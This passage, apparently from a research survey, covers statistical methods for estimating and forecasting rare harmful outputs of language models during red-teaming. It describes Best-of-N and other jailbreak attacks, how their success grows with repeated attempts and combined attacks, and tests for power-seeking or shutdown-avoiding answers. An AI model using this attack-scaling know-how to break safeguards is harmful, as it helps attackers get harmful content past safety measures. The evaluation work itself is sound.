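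A tester can limit the damage from a bad proposal Q by drawing half of the samples from the target P and weighting every sample y by P(y)/(½P(y) + ½Q(y)). No weight can then exceed 2, so the estimate is hardly ever worse than direct sampling with half as many samples. Angell and colleagues mix the models token by token, which gives weaker protection. With equal shares, the limit of 2 applies to each token, so ten mixed tokens can produce a weight as high as 1,024. Neither kind of mixing helps confirm an estimate of five in a trillion.

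### Tests with known answers

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on events whose probabilities they could calculate another way, such as whether a particular token appears in a model's continuation of "Once upon a time". The model assigns that token a probability at every step, even when it generates a different one. Adding up these probabilities along ordinary samples therefore gives an accurate estimate even for tokens that almost never appear.

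*Iterative Unalignment* trains a modified copy of the target to serve as the proposal. The training raises the probability of something associated with the event, such as the token itself, and penalises departures from the target at every step. The effective sample size determines how strong the penalty should be.

Tests on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, used ten tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens. After training, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling would need about 92 million samples, or 84,000 times as many. Even including training, the method used about 950 times less compute than direct sampling would.

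Training takes too much compute to be worthwhile for more common events. The table shows results for three words that had to appear in a given order within ten tokens, again with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten.

| Words | True probability | Direct samples | Proposal samples | Compute saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times (a loss) |
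| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times (a loss) |
| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

The direct-sampling figures are all about 3/p, as in the rule of three. Training a proposal becomes worthwhile at a probability of around 1 in 30,000 here, but a tester who wanted more precision would need more samples, so training would be a smaller share of the total work. When the three words could appear in any order, the savings were smaller, at most a factor of 11, because the proposal had to cover every order.

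Yang and colleagues also found that a standard measure of accuracy can make bad estimates look good. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while an estimate 100 times too high has a squared relative error of 9,801. A method that nearly always underestimates can therefore appear very accurate if its rare overestimates don't occur during the test. At a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰, the token with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement over direct sampling.

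None of these events was a harmful answer, and all of them had an obvious training signal. For an agent that might delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest training the proposal to issue more delete commands. The signal can cover harmless deletions, since the judge will discard them. But if it leaves out some way of losing the data, the proposal may rarely produce that failure, and the penalty for departing from the target can't correct the omission.

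### Copying promising answers

Splitting doesn't need a second model. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses them after a few words. Ten look like they might become harmful. The tester replaces those ten with 500 copies and keeps a random 500 of the other 990. The ten had a combined weight of 0.01, so each copy gets 0.01/500, or 0.00002. Each of the other 500 gets 0.99/500, or about 0.002. The target then finishes all 1,000 answers, and copies with the same opening can end differently because the later tokens are random. If three of the copies become harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000.

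With a true failure rate of 6 in 100,000, direct sampling has a 6% chance of finding any failure in 1,000 samples. If all failures came from promising openings, and each of those openings were equally likely to lead to failure, splitting would be as precise in this example as direct sampling with about 36 times as many samples.

*Weighted Ensemble* sampling repeats this step at regular checkpoints. Liu and colleagues brought the method from molecular simulations to language models in October 2026. At each checkpoint, a program sorts the partial answers into groups and gives each group about the same number of places. It fills those places by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights, and keeps the group's total weight the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, so poor grouping only adds noise.

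Splitting is also better than a steered proposal at catching failures that nobody anticipated. In the example, if a harmful answer could follow a harmless-looking opening, sampling the 500 ordinary answers would still find it at about half the rate of direct sampling.

The saving depends on how well the groups predict failure. Liu and colleagues measured this with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to detect toxic endings. From about a million direct samples, they estimated the probability of a toxic ending for one opening at 1.24 in 100,000. They then ran Weighted Ensemble repeatedly with 14,336 samples per run. Some versions grouped the answers by the model's internal activations at first and by the classifier's score later.

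| How the answers were grouped | Standard deviation between runs (per 100,000) | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.0 | 0.18 times |
| Classifier's score throughout | 4.8 | 0.38 times |
| Layer 3 activations for the latest token, then score | 2.9 | 1.01 times |
| The same combined with the final layer, then score | 2.1 | 2.02 times |
| Layer 4 activations averaged over all tokens, then score | 2.0 | 2.16 times |

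The best grouping roughly halved the number of samples needed, and two of the five were worse than direct sampling. The classifier's score alone was a poor guide, probably because a story's first few words rarely show whether it will turn toxic. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation was larger than the probability, and a 10% relative standard error would take about 3.7 million samples. Still, only 2.9% of those runs gave an estimate of zero, whereas direct sampling with the same budget would do so about 84% of the time.

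Liu and colleagues ran the estimator of Angell and colleagues on the same story. They don't give its efficiency, but its standard deviation of 3.7 implies an efficiency about 0.6 times that of direct sampling, far from a 10- to 20-fold saving. Their test on harmful questions suggests that their proposal was poorly tuned. On disinformation questions, it failed 2.3% of the time, while the target, Llama-3.1-8B, failed 2.6% of the time. A proposal that fails less often than the target can't save samples, so the comparison is weak evidence against well-tuned proposals, though it suggests that tuning them is difficult.

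On those questions, Weighted Ensemble estimated 2.2% with 1,024 samples, which was closer to the reference than the rival methods' estimates. But failures this common can be measured without a special method, because the same number of direct samples would have given a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, about the same as Weighted Ensemble's spread of 0.52.

Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. For another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more endings counted as failures, then reused the old samples. The true probability rose to 28.9 in 100,000. The best versions of Weighted Ensemble were within about 2% of this, while the estimator of Angell and colleagues was 58% too low. Its proposal favoured endings that met the original definition and rarely produced the ones that the new definition added.

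### Searching with a Markov chain

Dorman and colleagues (2026) take a third approach. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method samples from a series of versions of the target's output distribution, each biased more strongly towards texts that score high for the behaviour of interest. It samples with a *Markov chain*, which produces each new text by modifying the previous one, and combines the results to recover probabilities under the original model. Dorman and colleagues' experiments mostly measured how readable a small model's stories were.

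Yang and colleagues tried this method on their token events, giving it 1.38 times the compute of their own method, including training. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to how rarely small changes to a text lead from one way of producing the event to a very different one. They were testing a competitor's method, but the same problem could plausibly arise with harmful answers, which can differ completely from the refusals around them.

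### Rare inputs instead of rare outputs

Research on this problem in language models started with random inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token. They ran the model at temperature 0, so each input always gave the same output. The inputs included random Python code and Spanish words, and the models had one, two or four layers. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs per case to calculate reference probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They then gave each estimation method a budget of only 65,536 model calls.

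Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling over inputs, searching for strings that trigger a target token and weighting them by how likely they were to occur. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can calculate these weights. The weights are hard to calculate for most attacker models, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to send a given jailbreak.

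Another of their methods, *quadratic logit decomposition*, estimates the probability of a failure without finding an input that triggers it. It collects the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent, so that 65,536 real samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. To illustrate why this could help, Wu and Hilton use the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Searching for such an input would be hopeless, but the probability of any particular output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

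In their experiments, importance sampling did better than this recombination, and both beat direct sampling. But before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removed the adjustment and found that the importance-sampling methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens.

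Parulekar and Liu's method applies *adaptive multilevel splitting* to activations instead of text. It scores each activation vector by how close the target token is to being the model's most likely next token. In each round, it discards the lowest-scoring vectors, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below a minimum that rises each round. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of vectors that survive each round. Six rounds with a 10% survival rate would give an estimate of one in a million.

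This avoids searching through text, but the vectors come from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so any error in the fit biases the estimate. Some estimates for strings of hexadecimal characters were far too low for this reason. A vector also may not correspond to any real input, so a developer may get a probability of failure without an example of the failure to fix.

The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalised errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. For a safety claim, an estimate that is somewhat too high is usually less dangerous than one that is too low.

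### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the target | Preparation | Saving over direct sampling | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Example requests and tuning samples | 10 to 20 times fewer samples, excluding tuning | Small chat models, single questions |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | 38,400 training samples per token event | A loss for common events, over 800 times less compute for the rarest tokens | Words and profanity, up to 2.6 billion parameters |
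| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Activations, or just the ability to continue a partial answer | None | 0.18 to 2.16 times the efficiency on one story | A story model and small chat models |
| Splitting in activation space (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations | Fitting a distribution | No single figure | Single tokens, up to four layers |

An outside evaluator who only receives text can't use most of these methods. Importance sampling requires the target's probabilities for text that another model wrote, and steering or retraining the target requires its weights. Weighted Ensemble can use the judge's score alone, though that version was weaker, and the evaluator still has to pause an answer and continue it several times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a splitting method that works through a series of increasingly severe events and doesn't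 need access to the model's internals.

Rare failures are also hard to collect, which is a problem for methods that learn from examples of them. Yang and colleagues raise this about the steered proposal and about *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), whose method learns to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer will be a failure. Iterative Unalignment needs no such examples, but someone has to design its training signal.

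The methods also differ in how much judging they need. Importance sampling takes one verdict per finished answer, so fewer samples mean fewer calls to the judge. The amount of expert review barely changes, because an estimate with a 10% error still needs at least 100 or so failures that somebody has to confirm. If Weighted Ensemble groups partial answers by the judge's score, it needs a verdict on every one at every checkpoint, so ten checkpoints mean about ten times as many calls.

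None of these experiments covers reasoning models or agents, whose samples are the most expensive. Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending their method to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, but not to agents that use tools. For a reasoning model, the weight must include every reasoning token, even if the judge reads only the answer. At 5,000 tokens, a 10% difference per token would make the weights useless. Steering only the opening avoids this problem, but the change then has to influence a decision thousands of tokens later.

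For a multi-turn conversation, the tester also needs a simulated user, and the weights multiply across turns. An agent's tools are less of a problem for the weights, because the probability of a tool's response cancels out of the ratio if the tool responds in the same way to both models.

The pauses between an agent's tool calls are natural checkpoints for splitting. But copying a run means copying its files, databases and open web sessions as well as its text. Testers can do this in a sandbox they can save and restore, but not on the live internet.

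## Forecasting failures at large scale from small tests

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often a model fails on a single probe. Before a release, a developer also wants to know how the model will perform at a scale too expensive to test. Attackers may make 10,000 attempts at a request that the red team tried 100 times, and users may send a million different prompts when the red team sent 1,000.

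These two forecasts depend on opposite ends of the range of failure probabilities, so a method that suits one can be useless for the other. When attackers make more attempts on the same probes, the probes most likely to fail do so early, and the forecast then depends on how many probes have very low failure probabilities. When users send more prompts, the forecast depends mostly on the few prompts with the highest failure probabilities.

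### A power law in the number of attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, attacked commercial and open models with up to 10,000 randomly varied copies of each of 159 harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unvaried request succeeded 0.6% of the time, while the attack reached 41% of requests after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. On most models, the success rate roughly followed a power law:

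−ln(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b).

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded yet. Under the formula, this share then shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts, and that factor is two when b = 0.3.

Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate of their text attacks after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The error was 4.6 points when they included attacks through images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

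A power law is surprising because, if each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the variation in p across requests. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time for half of the requests, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth, and so on. With a hundred attempts per request, at least one succeeds for practically all of the first group, nearly two thirds of the second and few of the rest. With a thousand, at least one succeeds for practically all of the second group and nearly two thirds of the third. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore halves the share of requests for which none has succeeded, which is a power law.

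Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data. It failed on every request within the budget, so none of the requests were very resistant, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

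### SABER's formula

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a forecasting method based on the same idea. SABER assumes that the failure probability p varies across probes according to a *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The smaller α is, the more probes have failure probabilities close to zero.

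To find the share of probes that survive N attempts, they average (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N gives another density of the same form, with β + N in place of β. The average is therefore a ratio of two Beta functions, the constants that make such densities add up to 1:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) ≈ C·N^(−α).

C doesn't depend on N. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the formula for n attempts cancels it, which leaves a forecast anchored to the success rate that the tester has already measured:

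ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

The tester estimates α by finding the values of α and β that make the failure counts observed on each probe in the small test most likely. Under SABER's assumptions, these counts follow a *Beta-binomial distribution*, which accounts for probes that can fail but by chance did not in the small test.

Suppose 60% of probes fail at least once in 100 attempts and α is 0.3. For 10,000 attempts, (100/10,000)^0.3 is 0.25, so the share of probes with no failures is forecast to fall from 40% to 10%, which gives an ASR of 90%. If the small test only narrows α to between 0.2 and 0.4, the forecast ranges from 84% to 94%.

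The formula can also be used to calculate how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. In this example, reaching 95% takes 102,400 attempts per probe, but it would take only 3,200 if α were 0.6. A small α therefore means that risk grows slowly with further attempts, although Feng and colleagues say the opposite in their discussion of this formula.

### How well it forecasts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They sampled each request 10,000 times to establish the true success rates, then gave SABER 100 of those samples per request and had it forecast ASR@1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.)

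The baseline had an average error of 12.04 points. It uses each request's observed failure rate as the true rate, so it treats a request with no failures in 100 samples as one that can never fail. In the worked example, this baseline would forecast 60% for 10,000 attempts and for any larger number.

At the 2.5 cents per sample assumed earlier, 100 attempts on each of 159 requests cost about $400, while 1,000 attempts on each cost about $4,000, so the smaller test saves about $3,600. Within reason, the balance between the number of requests and the attempts on each has little effect on forecast error. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error stayed between 2.15 and 2.27 points whether they covered 40 requests or all 159.

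However, errors in percentage points can look small when a model fails nearly every probe. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, SABER forecast a success rate of 96.4%, and the true rate was 98.7%. The error was only 2.3 points, but the forecast share of requests the model would resist was 2.7 times the true share. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous for a safety claim than overestimating.

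### Attacks that change places

The attack that works best on one attempt can be the worst after 1,000 attempts. The table shows the three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, all graded by the same judge. The figures for one attempt are the averages of the fitted Beta distributions.

| Attack | ASR@1 | α | Measured ASR@1,000 | SABER's forecast from 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM (a trained attacker model) | 27% | 0.16 | 75.2% | 74.3% |
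| Jailbreak-R1 (a trained reasoning model) | 20% | 0.99 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Best-of-N | 15% | 0.37 | 92.6% | 89.4% |

ADV-LLM succeeds easily on some requests and hardly ever on others, so further attempts add little. Best-of-N has a modest chance of success on most requests and overtook ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt. If the fitted curve held, ADV-LLM would need roughly two million attempts per request to reach the success rate that Best-of-N reached in 1,000. A red team that picks its attack by single-attempt success would therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve by repeating a seemingly weaker attack many times.

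### Probes that run out too fast or never fail

SABER's main assumption is that failure rates across requests follow a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues tested this themselves and found an acceptable fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had failure rates near 0% or 100%. Longer-range forecasts rely more on this assumption because they depend on failure probabilities too low for the small test to measure.

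Biroli tested this with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests to two small Qwen models. He fitted SABER's Beta curve and a curve of his own to the results from 100 random variations of each request. SABER's forecasts of the share of requests on which every attempt failed were typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 2 on the other. His own were off by a factor of about 1.2.

For his curve, he assumes that failure probabilities roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which very low values become scarce faster than under any power law. The exponent then keeps rising with more attempts. In his data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within the first thousand. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then be too low, which fits the bias that Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both found.

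This is decent evidence that a fixed exponent is wrong, but the forecast doesn't yet save samples. Biroli's model used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 samples per request, three times the 10,000 attempts it predicted. His results also come from small models, although his curve kept its advantage with a stricter judge.

Some requests may never fail, in which case SABER's forecast will eventually be too high instead. A Beta distribution gives every probe a failure probability above zero, so the forecast always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe a version that sets aside a share of unbreakable probes. If that share is 20% in the worked example and α is still 0.3 for the rest, the forecast for 10,000 attempts drops from 90% to 75%. Testing with 100 samples per probe is barely enough to distinguish these two cases. Under Biroli's stricter labels, up to 43 of the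 400 requests never failed in 10,000 attempts, and even that shows only that each one's failure probability is probably below 0.03%.

A success rate can level off even when the remaining requests are breakable. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once the judge flagged an answer, and people reviewed the flags afterwards. If a reviewer overturned a flag, the request counted as unbroken even though the attack had ended early. This made the success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to level off.

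The attempts also have to differ from one another. An early run of *Depth, Not Breadth* used an unchanging prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 attempts were practically one attempt repeated. The researchers reran everything at temperature 1 and recommend counting the distinct answers to each request as a routine check.

Testers can check the curve without drawing more samples. If they have already recorded 100 attempts per probe, they can fit SABER to ten from each probe and see whether it predicts ASR@100. If the prediction is far off, they have good reason to distrust a forecast for 10,000 attempts, though an accurate prediction at 100 doesn't guarantee that the larger forecast is accurate.

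### The worst of many new prompts

For forecasts about prompts that nobody has tested yet, Jones and colleagues developed the *Gumbel-tail method*. It predicts the highest failure probability among n queries from a test of m queries drawn from the same source:

1. The tester estimates each query's failure probability p and converts it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.4.
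2. For each of the ten highest scores, the tester notes the share of queries that score at least that high. This is 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the next and so on.
3. The tester fits a straight line through these ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. The forecast for n queries is the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting it back gives p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

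The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues assume, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line puts the top 1% at a failure probability of 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and does so again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a failure probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, which is far higher than that of any tested query.

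Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. The failure was usually a particular harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% of the forecasts across all test sizes. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

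The average error across these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary red teaming, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. They counted an answer as a failure if it contained a keyword. Their forecasts of the worst query's failure probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. The forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether that probability would exceed 50%, which is useful for a warning but too unreliable for a release decision.

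The method also applies to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Its advantage was much smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. There, its average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

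Estimating the failure probabilities is the main expense. A test of 1,000 queries with 100 samples each costs $2,500 at 2.5 cents per sample. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries early if they are unlikely to reach the top ten, or using importance sampling.

### Ten points and a straight line

The whole forecast depends on ten queries, so small changes in them can change it a lot. If the line in the example had put the top 0.1% at 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

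The ten queries also have to resemble the worst ones that come later. If one query in 10,000 uses an approach that none of the others use, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, and the line fitted to the other queries won't show how well that approach works.

Like SABER's curve, the line has no ceiling below 100%, so as n grows, the forecast for the worst query approaches certain failure even if something about the model keeps every query's failure probability below 5%. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude but expect the method to extend to the billions of queries a deployed model receives. That would take at least three more orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that the line stays straight that far.

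Angell and colleagues took a more cautious approach that needs no line. They put a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful questions in a test set. If F is the share of test queries with a failure probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − F^n.

If 1% of the test queries fail more than 10% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will also fail that often. The predictions closely matched the results on the other 70% of paraphrases.

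This was an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues tackled. With 25 paraphrases of each question, a random split puts seven or eight of them in the test set on average, so the experiment tested predictions about new wordings of familiar questions. It provides no evidence about new questions. The method also can't predict anything worse than the worst query in the test, because above that level F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any number of new queries. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the Gumbel-tail method, which would remove this limit, but they don't report trying it.

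### Users and attackers who change

These forecasts all assume that future attempts or prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. For ordinary users, a developer can come close to meeting this assumption by testing on past traffic or running a small trial. Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast during deployment to warn the developer when the highest failure probability seen so far is approaching a dangerous level.

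Attackers have a reason to try attacks outside the tested distribution. SABER's α applies to only one combination of attack, target, judge and set of requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change if the requests change. Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks that revise each attempt based on the last reply.

An attacker can make a forecast wrong just by combining published attacks. Best-of-N alone needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues combined it with another published jailbreak, it needed 274. A perfect forecast for Best-of-N alone would therefore have overstated the number of attempts an attacker needed by a factor of about 20.

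## Estimating the failures that testing has not found

A forecast of an attack's success rate covers a failure that the tester has already defined, such as a harmful answer to a listed request. Before a release, a developer also wants to know how likely the model is to fail in a way that testing hasn't shown. Statisticians call the total probability of all outcomes not yet seen the *missing mass*. For a red team, these outcomes are kinds of failure. If the missing mass is 0.1%, about one in every 1,000 further samples will show a new kind of failure.

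The number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once gives a clue to how many kinds remain unseen. If a test keeps producing kinds of failure that never recur, there are probably many more to find. If every kind has appeared dozens of times, the tester has probably seen most of the kinds that this source of probes can produce.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose each sample has a probability p_i of showing failure kind i. The chance that this kind never appears in n samples is (1 − p_i)^n, so the average missing mass is

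Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n.

The chance that the kind appears exactly once is n·p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), because the one appearance can fall on any of the n samples. Adding this up over all kinds gives the average number of kinds seen once, f₁. Dividing by n leaves Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the average missing mass after n − 1 samples. One sample more or less hardly matters, so the tester can estimate the missing mass as

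f₁/n.

Alan Turing developed this estimate while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

Suppose a red team draws 10,000 samples and sees 12 kinds of failure exactly once. The estimated chance that the next sample shows a new kind of failure is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so a new kind should appear about once in the next 830 samples. Samples without a failure count towards the 10,000, and kinds seen twice or more don't affect the estimate.

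The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of failure are missing. A missing mass of 0.12% could consist of 12 kinds with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, or 1,200 kinds with a probability of 1 in a million each. *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage* (Good and Toulmin, 1956) gives a way to estimate how many new kinds a larger sample would add. Doubling the sample should add about f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …, where fₖ is the number of kinds seen exactly k times. If the red team also saw five kinds twice, three kinds three times, one kind four times and none more often, another 10,000 samples should add about 12 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 9 new kinds.

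Good and Toulmin warn that the variance of the estimate generally becomes very large when the enlarged sample is more than twice the size of the original. For a sample ten times as large, the formula multiplies f₁ by 9, f₂ by 9², and so on, and the same counts give an estimate of −4,671 new kinds.

### When the error bound swamps the estimate

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give an error bound that holds however the probabilities are distributed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no higher than

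f₁/n + (1 + √2)·√(ln(4/δ)/n).

With 10,000 samples and δ = 5%, the second term is 5.1 percentage points, so the red team that estimated 0.12% can only be sure that the missing mass is below 5.2%, which is 43 times the estimate. Shrinking the margin to 0.12 points would take about 18 million samples, which would cost roughly $440,000 at 2.5 cents each. The bound is useful only when the missing mass is large. If 3,000 of the 10,000 samples had each shown a kind of failure that appeared only once, the estimate would be 30%, give or take 5 points.

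The typical error is much smaller than this worst case. If the kinds of failure are rare and occur independently, the standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, which is 0.05% in the example. A rough 95% interval is then 0.03% to 0.21%, though the approximation is unreliable with counts this small.

A tester who needs a guarantee can pay $250 for a second batch of 10,000 samples. After the first 10,000 samples, the tester freezes the list of known kinds of failure, draws the second batch from the same source and counts the samples that show a kind not on the list. This is an ordinary failure count, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies. Twelve such samples would give an interval of 0.06% to 0.21% for the missing mass. If there were none, the missing mass would be below 0.03% at 95% confidence.

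*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends using f₁/n to decide when to release software and describes it as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports was at least as high as the true value 53% of the time.

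Their more useful point is that the meaning of the estimate depends on who does the sampling. If the samples are reports from ordinary users, f₁/n estimates the chance that the next user meets a new defect. If they come from a testing tool, it estimates the chance that the tool finds one. Likewise, a red team's 0.12% is the chance that its own next sample shows something new. A different team could have a much higher chance with the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's composition and instructions can change which risks it covers.

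### Software testing as species discovery

In testing, most experience with these estimates comes from *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a fuzzer like an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species is whatever the tester chooses to record, such as the path the input takes through the program's code. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species already found carry the information about those still missing. In a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved with more inputs.

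This approach also helps when a fuzzer has found no bugs. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new bug is then zero, because no bug has been seen exactly once, and it would be reckless to rely on that estimate. Böhme instead estimates the chance that the next input shows any new behaviour. This is an upper limit on the chance of a new bug, because an input that triggers a new bug also shows new behaviour.

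A red team whose target never failed could do something similar by grouping all the answers, including the harmless ones. The limit would probably be very loose, because a language model can produce a great many new harmless answers.

### The exponential cost of new discoveries

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly new discoveries become rarer. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total, recorded when each discovery occurred, and calculated how much sooner it would have come with more machines. They assumed that machines share their findings instantly, so real fuzzing would take more computing than they calculated.

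Finding the same bugs faster takes proportionally more machines. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine finds in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding additional bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, since each doubling added about the same number of vulnerabilities. On three of six other programs, the returns on one measure of new behaviour were even worse.

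If each input triggers a bug with probability p, the chance of having found that bug is close to zero when the number of inputs is far below 1/p and close to one when it is far above. Testing therefore tends to find each bug after around 1/p inputs. If the bugs' probabilities are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, every tenfold increase in inputs reveals about the same number of new bugs.

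Suppose a language model has ten kinds of failure in each tenfold range of probability. At 2.5 cents per sample, going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples costs $2,250 and finds about ten new kinds. The next ten cost $22,500, and the ten after that cost $225,000. New failures also become expensive to find much sooner in red teaming than in fuzzing. Most of the programs that Böhme and Falk tested could run more than 1,000 inputs a second, while taking 1,000 samples a second from the language model would cost $90,000 an hour.

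The law holds for language models only if the probabilities of different kinds of failure are spread out in this way. It fails if only one kind is left to find or if all kinds are equally likely, because then every failure has the same threshold. The closest evidence comes from the Best-of-N attacks of Hughes and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where each hundredfold increase in attempts added about 40 percentage points to the success rate, as the law would predict. But these attacks used a fixed list of requests, which may behave differently from new kinds of failure.

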